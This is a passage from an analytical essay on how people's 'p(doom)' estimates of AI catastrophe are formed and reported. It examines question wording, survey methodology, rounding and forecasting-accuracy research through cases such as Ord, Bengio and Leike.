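A gap between two published answers may therefore come from the speakers' beliefs, from how they understood the question, or from both. In the worked example, the wording alone produced a fivefold difference, so answers of 6% and 30% from two experts are weak evidence that they disagree. A gap between 0.1% and 90% is much more likely to reflect a real disagreement, but it could still come from different readings of the question. The people who expected a few thousand survivors gave a p(doom) of about zero while fearing the deaths of nearly everyone else.

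Averaging makes this harder to spot. Alice's 90% and Bob's 5% average 47.5%, which is far from what either believes about humanity losing power or about everyone dying. The average of a published list has the same problem if some people on it meant extinction and others meant any permanent loss of control. Adding more names doesn't help, because confusion over meaning won't cancel out the way random errors might. An average is much easier to interpret when everyone has answered the same written question, which specifies the event, deadline and conditions, as in Kruel's email.

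Some answers can still be compared when the questions differ, because an event can't be more probable than a broader event that includes it. Extinction within ten years can't be more likely than extinction this century, nor can extinction this century be more likely than an existential catastrophe of any kind this century. So if one person gives 30% for extinction this century and another gives 10% for any existential catastrophe in the same period, the first person must think both events are more likely than the second person does. If the first person instead gave 10% for extinction and the second gave 30% for any existential catastrophe, they might agree completely.

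## Did the people asked already have a number?

Two different p(doom)s are evidence of a disagreement only if each person had a probability in mind before being asked. News reports tend to imply that they did. In ABC News' *AI's dark in-joke* (2023), Bengio "shared" his, and according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), leading researchers "routinely debate and calculate" the risk of human extinction. But someone who has never thought of a percentage can make one up when asked, and in print it will look the same as one that took a year to work out.

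Suppose someone asks a woman how many cousins she has. She may know the answer, or she may have to count. If they then ask how many she would have liked, she might say "six" without ever having considered the question, and "ten" if they ask again the next day.

A p(doom) can come about in the same ways. A reported estimate is one the person had settled on before being asked. A constructed estimate is one the person works out when asked, using beliefs they already held, like the count of cousins. A manufactured estimate comes from the asking itself, because nothing the person believed favored one figure over another. It resembles what survey researchers call a non-attitude, an answer from someone who had no opinion on the matter before being asked. The difference is that a person can have strong opinions about AI and still have none about the probability of catastrophe.

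Four checks help to tell these apart:

- whether the person wrote down an estimate before the interview
- whether the reasons they give lead to the number
- whether they give the same answer when someone asks again
- how wide a range they give

An honest person can fail any of these checks, and someone who is bluffing can pass some of them. A 2023 interview can't have prompted an estimate written in 2020, but a conversation in 2019 could have. People can think of reasons for a number after giving it, and they can repeat it because they remember their last answer. A very wide range may be a careful summary of what someone believes or a polite way of not answering.

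A change of answer is also ambiguous, since the person may have had no settled number or may have had one and revised it. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. In 2023 he put his p(doom) above 80% and said that it had been about 20% two years earlier. Someone who can say what his number used to be has probably been keeping track of it.

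### Ord and Karnofsky wrote theirs down first

The philosopher Toby Ord published his estimate three years before the question became common. In *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's future, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within the next hundred years at about 1 in 10. He warned that each estimate in the book could easily be three times too high or too low, which for AI means from about 3% to 30%.

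Ord also gave reasoning that leads to his 10% estimate. Discussing the book that year, he put the chance of people building something more intelligent than humanity this century at about 50%, and the chance of losing control of the future if they did at about 20%. Multiplying these gives 10%. A list of public figures' p(doom)s also gives his as 10%, dated October 2023, but that entry may come from the book.

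None of this shows which number Ord thought of first. Someone who already felt that the risk was about 10% could have picked a half and a fifth because they multiply to a tenth. Either way, Ord didn't come up with his estimate because a podcast host asked him for one in 2023.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, also wrote about the risk before interviewers routinely asked about it. In 2022 he was working on "nearcasting", which he defined on his blog, Cold Takes, as answering strategic questions about transformative AI on the assumption that it arrives in a world much like today's. His nearcast involved an imaginary company, Magma, that has good reason to think it can build transformative AI within a year. He also noted on the blog that estimates of the risk from misaligned AI ranged from about 1% to about 99%.

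In an August 2022 essay, Karnofsky considered how likely AI would be to take over in the Magma scenario. He thought even this version of the question was far from easy. He emphasised that he didn't "currently have much sympathy for someone who's highly confident" in either direction, meaning anyone who put the odds under 10% or over 90%.

That sentence later became an entry in the list of p(doom)s, which gives Karnofsky's figure as 10–90%. But he was criticising other people's confidence. His criticism implies that any estimate of his own would fall between those limits, but it doesn't show that he had one. The entry also leaves out that he was writing only about a takeover, and only in the Magma scenario.

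Karnofsky's more specific figure is the 50% beside his name in the Astral Codex Ten list of March 2023. He recorded a podcast interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours on 25 and 28 July 2025, according to its *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. The host, Rob Wiblin, summarised him as giving roughly 50/50 odds of things going well "even if we remain reckless".

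The two 50s are some evidence of a stable view, but they are not quite the same answer, because the 2025 version assumes recklessness and counts any future that fails to go well. His 50/50 also fits within the 2022 range of 10–90%, but this is very weak evidence because nearly any answer would.

### Does Bengio's arithmetic give 20%?

Bengio told ABC, "I got around, like, 20 per cent probability that it turns out catastrophic." "I got" sounds like he is describing a calculation, and ABC News reported that he reached the figure from several inputs. These included his estimates of a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade, and a greater than 50% chance that AI, or people using it, would turn the technology against humanity at scale.

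These two can't produce 20% alone. Half of anything above 50% is more than 25%, so something else must have lowered the total. The likeliest candidate is in the next paragraph of the article, where Bengio says that the chances of holding off such attacks are good but not 100%, "maybe 50 per cent". If people hold off half of the attacks, the other half succeed. Writing *q* for the chance that someone or something turns AI against humanity, the calculation becomes

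0.5 × *q* × 0.5 = 0.25*q*.

The article says only that *q* is above 0.5, so the product is between 12.5% and 25%. It is 20% if *q* is 0.8, which is a reasonable reading of "greater than 50 per cent". Bengio's inputs are therefore compatible with his answer, but also with 15% or 23%.

His 50% for human-level AI also covers only the next ten years, while his 20% has no stated time limit. If AI might reach that level in the 2040s and cause a catastrophe then, the total should be higher than the product. He would need a lower *q*, or a better chance of holding off attacks, to get back to 20%.

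It is therefore hard to say whether Bengio derived the 20% from the inputs or fitted them to it afterwards. An interviewer could have tested this by changing one input and asking for a new estimate. For example, if *q* is 0.8 and Bengio becomes 90% sure of human-level AI within a decade, the calculation gives 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. An answer well above 20% would suggest that his estimate depended at least partly on the inputs. If he stayed at 20%, the number probably came from somewhere else.

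He may have had good reason not to work out his answer more carefully. He told ABC that even a 0.1% chance of doom would be enough for him to devote the rest of his life to preventing it. His answer was 200 times higher than that, so he would have done the same whether the true figure was 12% or 25%.

Bengio clearly had beliefs on which to base an estimate. For weeks he had been asking people to convince him that he shouldn't worry, and nobody had succeeded. He also gave separate opinions about when human-level AI would arrive, how people might misuse it and how well they could defend themselves. His 20% is best read as an estimate he constructed from these beliefs. He may have done so before the interview, in which case he was reporting a number he already had.

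### How Leike got 10–90%

Jan Leike's entry in the list is 10–90%, the same as Karnofsky's, but he arrived at it differently. In July 2023 he was head of alignment at OpenAI and was about to co-lead Superalignment, a new team that aimed to work out within four years how to align AI systems much smarter than people. He gave 80,000 Hours a nearly three-hour interview about the project. About 75 minutes in, Wiblin asked whether he would "venture to say" what his p(doom) was, and whether it had gone up or down over the past year.

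Leike didn't think the question was useful. He said his answer would depend more on "my current mood than any actual property of the world". He found it hard to answer because the future could go in many ways, and an accurate probability would mean adding up the chances of all the bad ones. He thought it mattered more to ask how much people could improve the odds, because even individual researchers could affect the outcome.

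Wiblin then said he hadn't spent much time trying to pin down his own p(doom), but guessed that it was "more than 10% and less than 90%". Leike replied, "Yeah. That's probably the range I would give too," and went back to his reasons for optimism.

Wiblin suggested the 10–90% range, and Leike agreed to it after saying that he had no stable answer. Nothing suggests that Leike would have chosen those limits himself, and he might have agreed just as readily to 5–80%. His agreement carries a little information, since he would presumably have objected if Wiblin had said 95%. But the range includes nearly everyone who isn't certain. Its limits correspond to odds of 1:9 and 9:1, which differ by a factor of 81.

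Leike's other remarks also fit poorly with the upper end of his range. He said that the problem was tractable and that his team's approach was "pretty likely going to work". He could still have seen a large risk, because he also worried about misuse, companies building unaligned AI anyway, and economic competition pushing people aside. Even so, someone who read only "10–90%" would not guess that he was optimistic on the show.

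Wiblin gave the same range as a more considered answer. He said that anything above 10% made the work extremely important, that anything below 90% left hope, and that his daily decisions would be the same anywhere between the two. Aryeh Englander, a graduate student writing his dissertation on such estimates, made the same argument in a comment on *p(doom)*, an essay by the AI critic Gary Marcus. If people would act the same way at every probability from 0.1 to 0.9, Englander wrote, they don't need a finer estimate once they know the answer lies in that range.

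*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* prints Wiblin's guess and Leike's reply and marks which words are the interviewer's. That is more careful than the list, which only puts a range beside Leike's name. But the quotation starts just after Leike called the question unhelpful, so readers see him accept the range without learning that he had objected.

### "Off the top of my head"

Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, gave a more ordinary quick answer in 2023. When an interviewer asked her for the probability of "Victoria Krakovna dying from AI before 2100", she said that 2100 was very far away, given how quickly the technology was developing, and then answered, "off the top of my head, I would say like 20 percent or something".

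Krakovna plainly had no figure ready. She may never have considered the question before, since the interviewer asked about her own death rather than humanity's. An AI disaster could kill her without killing most people, or she could die of something else in 2060, before a catastrophe in 2080. But she had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which works on the risks of AI, and her 20% looks like a quick estimate based on opinions she already held.

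A person can also work out a number carefully without being committed to it. Marcus admired a talk in which Katja Grace, who studies predictions about AI, went through a long calculation of the risk. She told the audience that the overall probability had come to 19% that morning, when she could think more clearly because she wasn't on a stage. She advised them not to take much notice of it, since she might change it the next day. Grace was reporting an estimate she already had reasons for, though she had arrived at the number only a few hours earlier.

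The setting she blamed for her muddled thinking was more comfortable than some others. At a 2023 workshop in the San Francisco Bay Area, Marcus found that the icebreaker was "say your name and give p(doom)". Participants had perhaps half a minute to think before their turn. Some would have arrived with a number, and the rest had to come up with one or risk being the only person without an answer.

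Someone who has been through a few introductions like this will have an answer ready for the next one. If a journalist then asks for their p(doom), they will reply promptly and consistently, and the number would pass as a reported estimate even if they had made it up on the spot a year before. They may also have picked it up from someone else, since *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* complains that people in Silicon Valley trade these numbers "a bit like baseball cards".

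In June 2025 a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, who had just taken part in a live debate about AI doom, admitted that like many people he had got his p(doom) "mostly through vibes". Before writing, he believed the risk was between 1% and 5%. He then tried to calculate it by giving a probability to each of a series of reassuring claims, such as 15% to AGI not arriving by 2040 and 20% to people being able to align superintelligence. Combining the whole series gave him a 30.63% chance of doom, at least six times what he had believed.

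He then reduced this by three factors. He used 0.75 because earlier prophecies of doom had failed, 0.2 because people with excellent forecasting records had given very low estimates, and 0.6 because AI developers and governments were behaving as though the risk were manageable:

0.3063 × 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.0276, or about 2.8%.

That is close to the middle of the range he started with. He told readers to be suspicious when a long analysis supports what its author already believed, though he promised that he had set out to find the truth. A commenter pointed out that nearly everything depended on the three reductions, and suspected that he would have chosen different ones if the first part had given a different result. The 0.2 matters most, since the same calculation gives about 14% without it. Another commenter objected that the study behind the 0.2 had deliberately recruited forecasters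 who were sceptical about AI.

The writer also made a mistake in the arithmetic. He called his reductions Bayes factors but multiplied the probability by them, when a Bayes factor should multiply the odds. A probability of 30.63% is odds of about 0.44 to 1. The three factors reduce those odds to about 0.04 to 1, which is a probability of 3.8%. The corrected answer is more than a third higher than the one he published, but it still falls between 1% and 5%. With this many adjustable inputs, a person can calculate honestly and still arrive at the estimate they started with.

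His final 2.76% has far more reasoning behind it than Krakovna's 20%, and readers can at least see which inputs to dispute. But it is unclear whether the reasoning changed his estimate at all, so the written derivation may not make the number more trustworthy. Of the people discussed here, only he and Grace gave figures that weren't round, and both warned their audience against relying on the result.

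It is harder to tell whether Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, the journalists who host the podcast *Hard Fork*, already had a number. The list gives 5–15% for Roose and 5% for Newton, without a date, reasons or the wording of the question. They could have settled on these figures after years of interviewing AI researchers, or said them in passing because guests expect hosts to have a number too. Without a record of how the numbers came up, there is no good reason to prefer either explanation. Roose's range is much narrower than Leike's, but that is weak evidence of a firmer view, because a narrow range is as easy to make up as a wide one.

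### Altman and Hassabis decline to give one

Some people don't answer the question with a number. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, appeared on *Hard Fork* in February 2024. His p(doom) in the list is ">0%", with a note quoting his description of the risk as "worth researching really carefully". Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has the same entry for an October 2025 interview, in which his words were "big enough to take seriously".

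Neither man's words contain a percentage. Somebody converted them to ">0%" to fit a column of numbers. That gives almost no information, because it covers one in a billion as well as 99%. "Big enough to take seriously" is more informative, but people differ on how big that is. Bengio would have considered 0.1% big enough.

Hassabis's and Altman's answers are evidence against the simplest version of the claim that interviewers create p(doom)s, which is that the question reliably draws a number out of everyone. Both men had talked about the dangers of AI for years, yet neither gave a number. However, both are practised at declining to answer, and a percentage from the head of an AI company makes an awkward headline for the company. Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic, did give a number, so the job alone doesn't explain why they didn't. They may have had no figure in mind, or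 they may have had one and kept it to themselves.

Marcus is a clearer case of someone with opinions but no number. In his essay *p(doom)*, he committed himself only to the view that the chance of humans going extinct any time soon was neither 0% nor 100%. He struggled to think of a realistic way for literally everyone to die, and thought a catastrophe that killed at least 1% of people was "a lot" more likely. He could judge which event was more probable without assigning a percentage to either. If an interviewer had insisted on a number, he might have given one, but it would have been more exact than anything he believed.

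### Sorting the twelve

Leaving out Marcus, who gave no figure and whom nobody recorded as being pressed for one, there are twelve people to sort.

| Group | People | What could change the sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Reported: 4 | Ord, Karnofsky, Hendrycks, Grace | Signs that their first figure was itself an improvised reply to someone |
| Constructed: 3 | Bengio, Krakovna, the forum writer | An earlier note showing that they had already settled on the number |
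| Manufactured: 1 | Leike | A private estimate that he preferred not to give |
| Can't be sorted: 4 | Roose, Newton, Altman, Hassabis | A fuller account of how the number came up, or of why there wasn't one |

Ord's placement is the most certain. Karnofsky is in the first group because of his 50%, not the 10–90% in the list, and Hendrycks's place there is based on his own memory. The forum writer could go in either of the first two groups, depending on whether his p(doom) is the 2.76% he calculated or the 1–5% he already believed.

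We can't infer much from these counts about how common each kind of answer is. These twelve people left an unusual amount of evidence, or are well known enough for someone to have listed them, and people who have written books and essays about AI risk are more likely than most to have a number ready. The counts might be very different for a sample of guests at San Francisco parties.

Manufactured estimates are also the hardest to recognise, because people who make up a number seldom say so. Leike is in that group only because he objected first and the transcript preserved his objection. If he had simply said "30%", he would have looked like Krakovna, an expert giving a quick answer based on years of work. So one in twelve is better read as a minimum. Even Leike's case isn't certain, because the transcript records only what he was willing to tell Wiblin that day, and he may have had a figure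 he didn't trust enough to say aloud.

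## Can asking for a probability create one?

Leike's exchange with Wiblin is a single case, but survey researchers have studied the same problem on a larger scale since the 1960s. They ask people about things they can't have thought about, or reword a question and see whether the answers change. These experiments give an idea of how often people will answer with very little to go on, and which kinds of question make this more likely, though they can't show what any one podcast guest believed.

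### Opinions on a law that never existed

The idea of a non-attitude comes from the political scientist Philip Converse. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), he analysed interviews in which researchers asked the same Americans the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews. If everyone had answered by tossing a coin, about 10 in 20 would have done so. You would get 13 if six of the 20 had a firm opinion and the other 14 were guessing, since about seven of the guessers would match their earlier answer by luck.

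Some of the people who switched sides could have changed their minds, so Converse checked whether opinions drifted over time. If they did, people's 1956 answers should match their 1958 answers better than their 1960 answers. But on whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, the 1956 answers predicted both later sets about equally well. He concluded that a minority held stable opinions on this question and that most of the others were answering more or less at random.

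Another political scientist, Christopher Achen, objected in 1975 that a vague question can make even someone with a firm opinion answer differently on different days. Once he allowed for this, people's opinions looked much more stable. Likewise, a guest whose p(doom) changes from one interview to the next may have a firm opinion but be answering a vague question.

George Bishop and three colleagues avoided this difficulty by asking about a law that did not exist, so nobody could have an informed opinion on it. For *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (1980), they asked people in the Cincinnati area whether they agreed with repealing the fictitious 1975 Public Affairs Act. About a third of respondents gave an opinion. When interviewers explicitly offered "no opinion" as an option, the share fell to about a tenth or less.

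Most people therefore admitted ignorance without help, and most of the invented opinions disappeared once interviewers made ignorance easy to admit. Podcast hosts seldom do this, and "What's your p(doom)?" assumes that the guest has one. But people can reason about an AI catastrophe, unlike the Public Affairs Act. Even the Cincinnati answers may not have been entirely random, since someone who disliked federal laws in general could have favoured repealing this one because of its name.

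Few people seem to think of AI as a cause of extinction until a survey mentions it. Rethink Priorities (2024) describes polls in which the Existential Risk Observatory asked Americans and Dutch people to name, in their own words, the top three possible causes of human extinction by 2100. About 7% of the Americans and 11% of the Dutch mentioned AI. The others may have had a view on AI without ranking it in their top three, but a pollster who asks for a percentage is probably leading many respondents to consider the matter for the first time.

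### Two lottery tickets

People can also have many relevant beliefs and still have no answer ready. Suppose one lottery ticket gives a 90% chance of £10 and another gives a 10% chance of £90, so that each pays £9 on average. Many people prefer the safer ticket, yet many of them put a higher price on the riskier one when asked the lowest price at which they would sell each. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic demonstrated this reversal with similar gambles in 1971.

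Slovic's explanation, developed in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), is that people often have no ranking of the tickets before someone asks. They work one out on the spot, and the form of the question affects how they do it. Asking for a price draws attention to the prizes, because both are sums of money. When people choose between the tickets, the chance of winning counts for more.

The people choosing between tickets already want money and dislike going home with nothing. The question affects only how much weight they give to each. If the larger prize rose from £90 to £900, nearly all of them would ask for more money for that ticket. The Cincinnati respondents had no beliefs about the Public Affairs Act to draw on, so any opinion they gave was invented.

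A guest can construct a p(doom) in the same way. She may believe both that alignment is hard and that companies would stop if they saw serious danger. Half an hour of questions about failed safety tests makes the difficulty of alignment more vivid to her, while half an hour on regulation might make her more hopeful that companies would stop. She could say 30% in one interview and 10% in the other without lying or making anything up.

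### When "50%" means "no idea"

Some people give a number to mean that they have no estimate. Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, examined surveys that had asked for the probabilities of fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer. Far more people had answered 50 than seemed reasonable. In two studies, the researchers traced the excess to open-ended questions, which let people give any number. The excess disappeared when the researchers provided a scale with the possible answers marked on it. Apparently some people had been saying 50 to mean "fifty-fifty", as in having no idea.

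*Verbal and Numerical Expressions of Probability* (De Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues, 2000) likewise describes people who say "50" for the phrase "fifty–fifty chance" without meaning 50%. These answers can badly distort an average when the event is unlikely. Suppose 80 people think a risk is 5%, and another 20 say 50 because they don't know. The average is 14%, nearly three times what the 80 people estimated. The median, the middle answer when all are ranked, is still 5%.

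"What's your p(doom)?" is an open-ended question about an event that many people consider unlikely, so some answers of 50% may mean "I don't know". Others are actual estimates, such as Christiano's "50-50", which closely matched a breakdown he published a few days later. A host can find out which a guest means by asking whether they would be surprised to learn that the true figure was 10%.

Rounding also makes a number look more exact than the belief behind it. In *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys*, Manski and Molinari (2010) found strong evidence that people round their answers in the Health and Retirement Study, which asks older Americans for the percent chance of various future events. Researchers usually take such answers at face value.

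Their remedy was to look at each person's other answers. Someone who says 37, 62 and 4 elsewhere in the survey probably means something very close to 40 when she says 40. Someone who uses only multiples of ten could mean anything from 35 to 45. If someone only answers 0, 50 or 100, a 50 might mean anything from 25 to 75. A podcast listener usually hears only one probability from a guest, so he can't make this comparison.

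People's rounding habits are fairly stable, according to *Tail and center rounding of probabilistic expectations* (Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari, 2022), which followed the same survey from 2002 to 2014. About half of respondents gave finer answers near 0 and 100 than in the middle, and only about 5% did the reverse. Respondents also used 25 and 75 more than other numbers ending in 5. The difference between a p(doom) of 1% and one of 3% is therefore more likely to be deliberate than the difference between 42% and 44% would be.

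Talking to a live interviewer seems to make people round more. *Video in Survey Interviews* compares three ways of asking the same questions: a live video call, a web questionnaire and recorded video of an interviewer. More people rounded at least one answer on live video than on the web, while those who watched recordings rounded least, so simply seeing and hearing an interviewer doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps people hurry when someone is waiting for them to speak. The effect was modest, since only two of the seven numerical questions individually showed a significant difference between live video and the web.

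A round number isn't necessarily an invented one. Ord had reasons for his 1 in 10, for example. From a round answer, a listener can infer only that the guest isn't claiming to distinguish it from nearby numbers.

### Asking AI researchers in three ways

Wording also affects answers to questions about AI risk itself. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. AI Impacts ran the survey in the autumn of 2023, as p(doom) was becoming a common interview question. Most participants answered one of three versions of an extinction question, so that the researchers could compare the wordings. Every version counted "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity alongside extinction.

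| What might cause extinction or disempowerment | Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

The estimates in the second row should not be higher than those in the first, because extinction caused by losing control of advanced AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI advances. Yet the second, narrower question produced a mean about a fifth higher and a median twice as high. The means are about 2.7 standard errors apart, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The survey's 2022 edition had the same pattern, also with medians of 5% and 10%.

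Mentioning loss of control may have helped people imagine how a catastrophe could happen, making it seem more likely. Some may also have read the question as asking for the chance of extinction if humans can't control AI, which could consistently be higher. Either way, a few words changed the result, and a newspaper could have reported the typical researcher's p(doom) as 5% or 10%, depending on which wording it used.

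The doubling of the median makes the shift look larger than it was. People tend to answer in multiples of five, so a median often stays the same until enough people move to the next round number, and then it jumps. The means, which don't jump in this way, suggest a smaller shift. They are also far above the medians because a minority gave high answers. Some of those people must have been very worried, while others may have written 50 to mean that they had no idea.

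With the 100-year limit added, the median stayed at 5% and the mean fell by less than two percentage points. Perhaps researchers thought nearly all the danger would come within a century. They may also have paid little attention to the deadline, as people often do when a question is about something frightening and vague.

Grace and colleagues also asked in the same survey what would happen if people built machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents divided 100% among outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad. On average they gave 9% to extremely bad outcomes "(e.g. human extinction)", compared with 14–19% in the three direct questions. If anything, the 9% should have been higher, because the question was conditional on the machines existing. Having to assign probability to good outcomes as well may have lowered it.

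Even the predicted dates depended on how the question was asked. The researchers asked some people for the year by which such machines would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being feasible. They gave others a set of years and asked for the probabilities. The estimates implied a 50% chance within 17 years when people supplied the dates and 34 years when they supplied the probabilities. Kruel asked for dates in his 2011 email, so the answers he received might have looked less urgent if he had asked for percentages.

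Comparing separate surveys is much less informative than comparing people who answered different versions of one survey. A survey of the audience at a public event at Harvard University adapted the first question in the table. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer before the talk was in the 40–60% band, about ten times the 5% from the researchers who answered the original question. But it lists other differences that could explain the gap: the audience had chosen to attend, they picked from bands instead of writing a number, the question added the condition that AI development was "unimpeded", and AI had advanced a great deal in the two years between the surveys.

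### From 2% to 1 in 30 million

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the X-Risk Persuasion Tournament, found the largest known effect of answer format on estimates of extinction risk. Its report *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023) includes a survey of 912 college graduates who weren't in the tournament. When asked for a percentage, they gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

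In a follow-up, the institute asked people from the same sample to complete the phrase "1 in X" instead. It also showed them ten examples for comparison, ranging from a coin landing tails (1 in 2) through death by lightning (1 in 300,000) to a newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). The median estimate was now 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

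Since 2% is 1 in 50, the estimate for AI fell by a factor of 600,000. No news about AI could account for that. Most of these people can't have had a probability in mind, or they would have given roughly the same one in either format, as someone who knows a distance in miles can give it roughly in kilometres.

Respondents may still have had beliefs about the risk. They rated extinction from any cause 2.5 times as likely as extinction from AI in the percentage format, and twice as likely in the new format. The ratio changed little, though both estimates fell sharply. This suggests that people roughly knew how the two risks compared, and could probably have said that both were small, but didn't know where "small" belonged on the scale, so their numbers depended on the format.

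The format could account for part of the drop. People who think in whole percentages can't choose anything between 0 and 1%, and 1% is still 300,000 times as large as 1 in 30 million. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) also explains that "1 in 20" generally seems riskier than "5%". Someone who wants to call a danger remote might therefore be content with 1% but find "1 in 1,000" too alarming and choose a much bigger X.

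But the institute had changed two things at once, and seven or more of the examples might have lowered the answers even if people had still been using percentages. To separate the two explanations, researchers could show half of a new sample the same ten examples as percentages, with lightning at about 0.0003%. They could give the other half the "1 in X" format with only everyday examples, such as 1 in 6 for rolling a five. If only the group shown the rare examples gave lower estimates, the format would have had little effect.

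Grace and colleagues discuss this result as a warning about their own survey. They think a similar effect might apply to AI researchers to some extent, though training in mathematics could reduce it. They also noticed that participants who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher numbers, which suggests to them that showing researchers more examples of risks would not radically lower their answers. That inference is reasonable, but people who already found the risk alarming are more likely to have spent time thinking about it. Only a test on researchers could settle how much their estimates depend on the format.

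### What precise numbers are worth

People still have good reason to give numbers rather than words. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, American military chiefs privately put the chance that Cuban exiles could topple Fidel Castro at about 30%. They told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success", and he took this to mean that the odds were good. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) uses the story to introduce a large test of whether precise probabilities carry information that vaguer ones lose.

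Their data came from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence agency sponsored between 2011 and 2015. Volunteers gave probabilities for events such as North Korea detonating a nuclear bomb before a particular date. The researchers analysed 888,328 forecasts from 1,832 people on 380 questions. They scored each forecast by its squared error. If *p* is the probability someone gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, the score is

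(*p* − *o*)²,

so a lower score is better. The average of such scores is called a Brier score.

The researchers then made the forecasts vaguer and scored them again. They divided the scale from 0 to 100% into equal bins and moved every forecast to the middle of its bin. With two bins, which correspond roughly to "unlikely" and "likely", a forecast of 2% becomes 25%. If the event doesn't happen, the score worsens from 0.0004 to 0.0625, even though both forecasts count as "unlikely". Rounding can also improve scores by making overconfident forecasts less extreme, so it wasn't obvious beforehand that the vaguer forecasts would do worse overall.

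With two bins, the average score was 31% worse, with three it was 12% worse, and with seven equal bins it was only about 2% worse. The losses were much larger for the "superforecasters", the top 2% of performers in each year of the tournament. Their average score was 562% worse with two bins and 40% worse with seven. The detail in their answers clearly made them more accurate, although these percentages are so high partly because the superforecasters' errors were tiny to begin with.

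Friedman and colleagues also estimated how many bins each person could use before finer distinctions stopped improving the forecasts. The average superforecaster could use 11.3. There are eleven multiples of ten from 0 to 100, so even the best forecasters would lose little by rounding to the nearest ten on a typical question. For an ordinary forecaster with an average record, the researchers' simplest model implies between three and four bins. This is probably an underestimate, because fine distinctions are harder to detect in people who made fewer forecasts.

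The value of precision didn't depend on having a degree or being good with numbers, once the researchers accounted for forecasting skill. It was greater among people who had answered more questions, worked in a team or taken an hour's training in probability. A person who gives only vague answers can therefore probably learn to do better, which counts against dismissing a rough p(doom) as guesswork.

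### Seventy-six days and a century

The tournament forecasters could learn from their mistakes quickly. They made their forecasts an average of 76 days before a question closed, so someone who was overconfident in March could see the mistakes by June and adjust. Nobody has received this kind of feedback on a p(doom), so even people who have been answering the question since 2023 have practiced without it.

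Feedback also lets other people judge whether a forecaster's precision means anything. Across 200 comparable questions, a forecaster who gives 5% each time should see about ten of the events happen, and one who gives 10% should see about 20. A single outcome can't distinguish between them. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that any one probability is hard to judge, because a bad result may come from poor judgement or bad luck.

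Every question in the tournament concerned a unique event, as a question about AI catastrophe does, so uniqueness isn't the problem. North Korea, for example, either would or wouldn't test a bomb before a given date. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) mention that many people doubt whether unique events can have probabilities at all, but the forecasters could still learn from one question to the next, because there were hundreds of questions and each had an answer within months.

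A survey from 2005 falls somewhere between the tournament and p(doom). *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts how Fischhoff and his colleagues asked public health and technology experts for the probability that the H5N1 bird flu virus would start to spread efficiently between people within three years. "Efficiently" meant through at least two generations of human infection. By the autumn of 2008, this clearly hadn't happened. The outcome slightly favored an expert who had said 10% over one who had said 40%, but either could have been right, and people who give a p(doom) don't get even this weak a test of their answers.

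Before reporters were writing about p(doom), Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit existential risk badly. Feedback on accuracy comes too slowly, and it is hard to find nearer events that reliably indicate the long-run outcome. Philip Tetlock had led the Good Judgment Project and done much to establish that precise forecasts are useful.

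The tournament data also give less support for fine distinctions among small probabilities, which matter most for anyone whose p(doom) is low. When Friedman and colleagues rounded forecasts below about 14% to the middle of that range, the average score got worse but the median score got slightly better. Rounding clearly made superforecasters less accurate. For everyone else, the evidence that a 2% forecast was more informative than the same forecast rounded to 7% was mixed, even on questions that closed within months.

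Listeners can still learn how worried a speaker is from a precise p(doom), even without evidence that the number is accurate. Someone who says 2% almost certainly worries less than someone who says 60%, so long as they are talking about the same event. But the tournament can't establish that either number is close to the truth, or that moving from 10% to 12% reflects anything the speaker has learned about the world.

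### How far this applies to podcast guests

Most participants in these experiments were members of the public answering unfamiliar questions, while many podcast guests had studied AI risk for years. The fictitious-law result applies well to someone hearing about p(doom) for the first time, but poorly to Ord, who had published his number before most people had heard the question.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts are highly skilled in machine learning but have had limited exposure to the central concepts of AI safety. A guest who designs chips or trains image generators may never have considered how likely a catastrophe is, and an interviewer can easily mistake their quick answer for a professional judgement.

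Estimates seem more stable among people who have thought about the question. In the X-Risk Persuasion Tournament, specialists in the risks and superforecasters spent four months trying to persuade each other, with incentives to share their best arguments. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that neither side materially moved the other. If the specialists had been picking numbers at random, their pessimism probably would not have survived four months of argument. This is evidence that they held real opinions, but not that their probabilities were accurate, because stubbornness could also have preserved a badly founded estimate.

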